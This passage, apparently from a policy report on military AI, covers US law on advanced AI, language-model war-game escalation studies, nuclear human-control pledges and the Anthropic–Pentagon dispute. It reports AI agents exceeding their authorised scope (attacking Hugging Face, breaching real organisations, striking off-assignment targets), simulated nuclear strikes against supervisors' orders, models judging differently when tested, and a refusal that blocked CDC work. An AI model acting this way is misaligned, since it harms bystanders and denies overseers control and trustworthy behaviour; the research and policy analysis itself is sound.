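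An untested model can also do harm without giving its owner any advantage, for example by misidentifying a bus in a war the owner is winning anyway. Weisiger expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, and expects motivated enemies to look for them. That is a reason to test it carefully even if he is right about everything else.

Dumbacher's history also gives little reason to expect that rules will catch up. States have signed binding treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whose effects are visible and terrible. They have agreed on little for cyberattacks beyond non-binding norms and confidence-building measures. No international agreement restricts automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War.

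### Whether moving faster would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks instead that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. This uncertainty leads governments to assume the worst. The early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, brought repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba partly because Washington and Moscow misjudged each other. On this view, a quick and fairly open move to AGI would shorten the dangerous period. Afterwards, AGI might help prevent wars by showing leaders how a blockade or a troop movement would look to the other side.

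Her case depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of each other's progress. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The editors of the collection say the crux is whether competition itself makes openness less likely. So far the military side of the race is not very open. American forces are putting commercial models on secret networks, and Slotkin mentioned that senators had recently received a classified briefing on the race with China.

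Kreps envisions AGI as a forecasting tool for leaders and says it would not acquire targets or control weapons. Someone could accept her argument for speed and still want strict limits on AGI in combat systems.

### Restraint by one side

Pentagon officials more often object that American restraint would give China the advantage. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed calls for a slowdown. Eleven days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development the same day.

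Stanley has a point, especially where machines already fight machines, as the Phalanx gun does. If an enemy sends a thousand coordinated drones, a navy that requires a person to approve each shot will probably lose ships. And if the United States decided to stop developing AI, China would have no obligation to follow.

But a state can develop a model as quickly as it likes and still refuse to connect it to a launcher until it passes certain tests. If Slotkin is right that China is 6 to 12 months behind, a three-month test would use up a quarter to a half of the lead for that model in that role. That is a real loss, but developers could keep working on the next model during the test, and analysts could still use the same model to summarise reports. The objection is therefore much stronger against a one-sided halt to development than against testing before a model can help select targets.

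Brundage also argues that restraint could be mutual, because neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. Both could accept minimum standards for human oversight if each could check that the other was complying. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, propose an "AI cartel" of states and companies to enforce such standards. Brundage thinks governments could start by tracking the advanced chips that large models need. But he admits that this wouldn't show what people are running on the chips, which is what matters for a combat system.

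### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The bill gave the committee five duties and defined AGI as AI "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Much of it concerned how to acquire AGI. The committee was to develop an adoption strategy that considered purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. The only safeguards in the strategy were "ethical and policy guardrails".

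DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that House and Senate negotiators had put a revised version into the annual defence bill, whose text lawmakers released in December. The bill became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, holds the final text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress dropped the definition of AGI and the financing ideas. It added a sixth duty, technical guardrails, the ability of humans to override AI, and a requirement to meet at least once every three months. The law still requires the Pentagon to plan for adopting advanced AI, but it contains much more on governing it than Rounds's bill did.

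The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are the co-chairs. The other named members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance) and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defence can add representatives of the military departments, innovation centres and other Pentagon offices. Oddly, the under secretary for policy has no guaranteed seat, despite helping to approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

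Congress gave the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks. This includes systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.
2. Forecast how models and related technologies, such as agents, new chips and data centres, could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to develop AGI.
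4. Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI in the department's networks and systems would affect operations and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The word "approach" is sensible, because a policy that applied only after AGI arrived would have to wait for people to agree that it had. "More advanced than any existing" is harder to interpret. If "existing" refers to December 2025, GPT-6 Astra probably qualifies, since OpenAI released it nine months later. If it refers to the time of reading, the policy never covers a model already in service. The ambiguity has little practical effect, because the committee's duties on operations and strategy cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, which includes models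 such as Claude and ChatGPT on either reading. The missing definition of AGI also matters less than it would in a ban, because the law attaches no consequence to a system becoming AGI.

### Guardrails and human override

The strategy is the part of the committee's work closest to combat systems. It must set out "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that prevent misuse and maintain "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". An admiral who thinks human approval would lose him a ship could call it impractical and stay within the law. The word "appropriate" also leaves room for judgment, as it does in Directive 3000.09.

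The committee must also assess how AI would affect commanders, including their ability to override it through technical, policy or other operational controls, though the law doesn't require any weapon to have such controls. A technical control might be software that blocks any weapon release without a code from an officer. A policy control might be an order that a second officer must confirm each target, and an operational one might be a radio link kept open so that someone can recall a drone. Each of these can fail, since jamming can cut the link and a hurried second officer may confirm a target without looking.

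### What Section 1535 does not do

The section requires only that the leaders of the Department of Defense set up a committee, hold meetings and report. It places no duty on AI companies, intelligence agencies outside the department or allied forces. Its deadlines are set by date, so a sudden jump in what models can do creates no new duty. It sets no threshold of capability or risk above which the department must stop, test or ask permission. The department could connect a general-purpose model to a launcher without consulting the committee, provided it followed its other rules.

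Congress also did not give the committee its own staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the difficult disagreements. They note that such committees sometimes mainly signal to Congress that the Pentagon is paying attention. But the Pentagon has also used similar committees to spur action on software and autonomous systems, and having to report to Congress gives senior officials a reason to think about AGI at all.

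The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Publication may be Section 1535's most useful safeguard, because outsiders will be able to see which guardrails the department considers practical. The section's requirements end on 31 December 2027. In the eleven months between the report's deadline and that date, the committee must keep meeting but does not have to give Congress anything more in writing. Section 1535 is a very light first stage of progressive regulation, and the law does not schedule a second stage.

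### Whether the committee exists

The department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material available by 30 June showed whether it had met the deadline or whether the committee had held a meeting. This doesn't prove that the department missed the deadline, because the law requires no announcement. In early March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", which is too vague to settle the question. Banks had asked in his letter for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee. If the committee started late, it may have met only three or four times by the time its report is due.

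In July 2026 Congress was still negotiating the final text of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The House and Senate drafts both had provisions on autonomous weapons, and the Senate's were much more detailed. However, the analysis by Basumallik and colleagues mentions no change to the committee in either draft.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered a more ambitious amendment in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. Its staff would define tiers of AGI, run war games about crises that advanced AI might cause and write response plans. They would also assess whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure central project, a step that might speed up the race. Harrigan defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across many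 fields, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. That would still be hard to test, but the tiers could one day serve as thresholds if Congress attached duties to them. The amendment attaches no such duties to weapons, and it has no force unless the final act includes it.

### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

A second body now works on some of the same issues. On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general and implies no particular level of ability. The Pentagon has since renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". Officials said its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames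 Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

The Force is a task force that writes recommendations, and its connection to defence is mainly through its members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member and Emil Michael as one of three vice chairs. As under secretary for research, Michael also sits on the Steering Committee and oversees the Pentagon's AI office. He will therefore help write both bodies' advice on the risks of AI while being responsible for getting it to the troops quickly.

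Most of the Force's reported subjects are civilian, such as banking, energy and the water supply. The subject most likely to matter for combat systems is "model control and accountability", one of three areas on which the Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). No published account describes the Force as having authority over weapons. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

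The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish, until about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Steering Committee's deadline. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The Steering Committee, by contrast, is backed by a law that requires its report to be public.

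## War games played by language models, and human control of nuclear launch

War games provide the closest available evidence of how general-purpose models would behave if armed forces gave them a part in command. In these experiments, language models play the leaders or advisers of countries in a crisis, and researchers record how far they escalate. The models often escalate, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, but the rates vary too much with the design of the game to predict what would happen in a real war. Most nuclear-armed states have accepted that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. This narrow restriction still allows models to influence what those people know and which options they see.

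### The first experiments, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight imaginary nations with partly conflicting aims. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten runs of each of three scenarios (one peaceful, one that began after an invasion and one after a cyberattack), for 150 runs in total. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack, and could take at most three besides sending messages. A separate model then described the consequences.

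To measure escalation, the researchers gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that took one de-escalating, one posturing and one non-violent escalating action in a day scored 14. They then averaged the eight nations' scores.

None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and all built up their forces. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run, and its escalation score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, took about 20 per run, or roughly 7% of its actions, so safety training made a difference.

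However, the score adds up actions, so it rises when a model takes more of them. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 used no violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are a better guide than the score.

That game also had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated whole teams in 80 games per set-up. The players advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia, and they had to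 plan a response. They had 21 possible actions over the two moves, none of them nuclear.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalating ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the human level when they first wrote out the team's discussion, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

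Some of the odder results matter more for controlling such a model. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, although avoiding escalation was one of them, ranked below protecting American lives. Describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model's choices.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

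*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, describes a much more detailed game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with battlefield ("tactical") nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and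 showed the change only to the side that had chosen the action.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing badly. Threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

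The last column is easy to misread because two of its three cases of all-out war were accidents. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so they may have inflated the other columns too.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every match against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of its matches when there was. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different storylines, which may explain some of the change. Even so, a tester who had watched only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was almost too restrained, and Payne recommends testing models under different time limits.

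Payne also takes the results as a sign that models don't share the human taboo against nuclear use. His territory rule makes that hard to judge, because a player lost ground if it escalated less than its opponent and lost more if it conceded, and nobody died in the game. Models that worked out how to win such a game would use nuclear weapons whatever they had learned about the taboo.

### Nuclear decisions one at a time

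Two studies from August 2026 test language models on a single decision instead of a long contest, which makes it practical to repeat each question many times.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also develops military AI. It uses 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varies which country the model is advising and how threatening the situation sounds. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The paper measured the share of answers that picked either nuclear option.

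That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

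The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once and got "threaten nuclear force" might have got "no escalation" or a conventional threat on asking again.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the language used. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. They chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch and guaranteed victory. Touchent ran three versions, in which the country was losing, level or already winning, in four languages, 30 times each. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched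 in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language.

### From the game to a war

All three of these 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, and a rough comparison shows that its results carry over badly from one study design to another. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions, in 17% to 100% of Payne's games, depending on the deadline, and in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs.

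The spread comes partly from the studies counting different things. Jensen counted answers, while Payne counted games, which averaged almost 16 turns with two decisions per turn. If both sides chose nuclear use in 1% of decisions, and each decision were independent, about a quarter of such games would still include at least one nuclear strike. The rest probably comes from what the designers told the models and what they rewarded. Touchent's prompt included the statement that the country's leaders "expect you to WIN" but did not mention civilians.

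Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's decisions. When Touchent added an instruction to do all reasoning in English, Claude's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. With "Japanese" in place of "English", the rate was 37%. Prompt changes can also make models escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to Rivera's game, found that escalation fell substantially, and concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The result suggests that escalation is not built in, but a safeguard that consists of a few sentences in a prompt can fail if somebody edits them.

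Nothing was at stake in any of these games, and the models may have recognized that. Several models refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, told their models that actions would have real consequences. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments also differed between test conditions and ordinary ones. A model in a real headquarters might be more cautious than the models in the games, or less cautious if it receives the crisis as a string of routine planning tasks.

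People aren't reliably restrained in hypothetical wars either. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that more than half of the Americans in their survey would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, though Payne notes that this may be partly luck. Of the studies described here, only Lamparth's had people and models play the same game, and its models are now old. Developers have since replaced all of Payne's models too, and none of the studies included GPT-6 Astra.

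No one knows why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suspect that scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learn from those writings. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute, and they treat the cause as an open question. The cause is harder to identify because a model often referees the game as well. If the referee describes every clash in dramatic terms, the players will respond to a more dangerous situation than their moves created. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no such game should inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use). He would use the games to find a model's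 failures before it advises anyone.

If a model recommends a nuclear strike in even one war game, however artificial, that refutes the claim that it never does so. The claim would remain unproven even after a thousand games without such a recommendation. The experiments are therefore a strong reason to test a model in its exact military set-up before relying on it, but they don't provide a good estimate of how often it would start a nuclear war.

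### Agents that went beyond their orders

Besides escalating within a list of permitted moves, a model may ignore its limits altogether. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some carried out simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. In 2026 similar disobedience had effects outside simulations. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of hacking ability, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September The Next Web reported on British government tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before its release with its cyber safeguards off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in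 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of these systems was military, and tests of hacking invite aggressive behaviour. But a weapon's permitted area and target types are also an authorised scope, so these incidents may be more relevant to combat systems than simulated nuclear crises are.

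### The promise that people will decide

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States and China had not said this together before. The statement applies to any kind of machine, including a general-purpose model, whatever its level of capability. But it is a political statement without definitions or inspections, and Biden left office two months later.

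A summit on military AI in Seoul had produced broader wording that September. Its Blueprint for Action calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States, Britain and France had used the same formula in 2022. About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, which is not legally binding. China attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the follow-up summit in Spain in February 2026, and that the United States and China did not.

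According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This restriction is probably easier to accept than any on conventional weapons because a government gives up little by agreeing to it. No government is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without its approval, and the decision would come up very rarely. A commander who approves hundreds of conventional strikes a day has a much stronger reason to hand over some of the work to a machine.

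Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 similarly makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It also mentions checking communications from command authorities, where a forged or garbled message could be disastrous. The section covers any use of AI, but it only states policy and sets no penalty or test for a system to pass.

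Some members of Congress want a law, not just a policy, to keep nuclear launch under human control. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would forbid the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Either prohibition would apply only to the United States.

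In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear forces. It calls for human control and oversight of those systems, but is not binding. More than 110 states voted for it and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia were among the handful that voted against, although both have said that people will control the decision to launch. The vote suggests that states find it harder to agree when a text also covers supporting systems, such as warning sensors and communication networks.

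### Warning, analysis and advice

A president who personally gives a nuclear order keeps the promise made in Lima, even if a model produced everything the president read beforehand. The US military intends to use AI to support nuclear decisions in this way. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

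On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and he correctly reported a false alarm. He also knew that the system was new and could see how little information it provided. A model that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data might catch such an error sooner. It might also describe the same false signal in a fluent paragraph ending with "high confidence", and an officer would have little time to check the underlying data. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and after detection and the first checks the president may have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond.

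A language model used for analysis can also mislead people, though more slowly. Suppose several Chinese submarines leave port in a tense week, and a model summarises a thousand reports about it. If the summary leaves out the one report that mentions a scheduled exercise, the departure looks like preparation for war, and the people who set the alert level may raise it.

The Seoul wording comes closest to covering these cases because it includes actions "critical to informing" a decision. But it calls only for human control and involvement, and a government could say that an officer who reads and forwards the model's summary provides both. It does not require that anyone check the summary against the original reports or that the president know a model wrote it.

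Advice may be the hardest part to regulate, because a list of options influences a decision without making it. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. A staff might ask a model for three responses to a border clash and receive a nuclear threat as one of them. If they ran the same request again, they might get only a protest, a blockade and a call to the other capital. The president would still choose freely, but the options presented would depend on which run the staff used.

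## Claude in US military systems and the limits its developer set

Anthropic let American forces use Claude for most purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the department declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered Claude's removal from military systems. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. A developer's limits can keep its own model out of a weapon, but an armed force can still buy a model from another company.

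### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, versions of the model for national-security work, through partner companies' platforms. The fullest public account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National Law Review calls Anthropic the first leading AI developer to deploy models on classified government networks. Anthropic's two limits applied throughout, and the department recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

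The conflict started in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" a condition of every new AI contract, which probably left Michael little room to compromise.

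In January American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported the following month that the department had used Claude in the operation, though no public account establishes what the model did. It might have helped plan the raid or only summarised documents. An Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a defence software vendor, and Michael took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that defence officials nevertheless began to doubt whether they could depend on Claude during operations.

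On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that these threats fit together badly, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

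Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He made the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract.

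The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, while Claude was still on military networks. Press reports said the targeting systems American forces used there included Claude. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that, according to the military, humans made the final decisions. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did not apply if an officer approved the target.

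On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The BBC reported in October that the department had stopped using them and taken them out of Maven.

### How the limits worked

Anthropic's limit on weapons was a term in the usage policy that partner companies accepted when they supplied Claude to the department. It covered strikes that Claude would carry out entirely by itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the model identifying an object as a military target, determining that it meets the criteria for attack, and launching the strike. The term applied to every version of Claude, however capable, so nobody needed to define AGI to know when it took effect.

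Lin found that the limit was "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. To enforce the limit, it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else, such as a whistleblower or a journalist, and then go to court or refuse to supply new models.

A developer can also train a model to refuse. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of written principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. These refusals apply to anyone who uses the model, even on a network the developer can't see. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a fix. The commercial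 version also has filters that can interrupt harmful activity as it happens, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores Anthropic can't read.

The limit on autonomous weapons is especially hard to train into a model, because the model can't detect where its output goes. The same prompt can produce "engage vehicle 3" whether the words go to an officer or to a launcher. If the model refused every such request, it would also refuse the decision support that Anthropic allowed. Users could easily get around a narrower rule, under which the model refused only when the prompt mentioned a launcher, by leaving that detail out.

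Control of updates gives the developer limited influence after the sale. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model, and the department decides whether to use it. Anthropic could withhold a better model or train stricter behaviour into it, but the department could keep the old one. Keeping the old model becomes a greater disadvantage as other countries' models improve. Hegseth's 30-day target also leaves little time to check a new model for unwelcome changes.

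### The Pentagon's objection

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither controls a company's usage policy. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons today might forbid something else next year, perhaps for commercial reasons. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

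Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A ship's captain with missiles approaching has no time for such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. But even an offer to grant exceptions, which Anthropic may have meant as a concession, puts a company in the position of approving an attack.

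The department also worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour while troops were fighting. He repeated this in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training harmful behaviour into it. They said that access to models already in service was not the department's "true concern".

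Lin therefore had good reason to reject the fear of a remote shutdown. But a milder worry remains, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse a request. Suppose the Navy connected Claude to software that defends a ship against drones. If the model had been trained never to choose targets by itself, tests would probably reveal it. They might miss a rarer refusal that occurs only when the radar also shows a civilian ferry. The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned about this sort of failure. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

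But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI. If the danger is an unpredictable refusal, the department should test for it in ChatGPT and Gemini as well. That danger is also a reason to keep any such model out of a system that has to fire within seconds, which is close to what Anthropic asked for.

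The department said it did not want to do what the limits forbade. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the limits would have barely restricted the department at the time. The two sides mainly disagreed over who would decide whether to allow these uses if the department later wanted them.

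### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument on weapons is mainly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Models like Claude sometimes produce outputs their developers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

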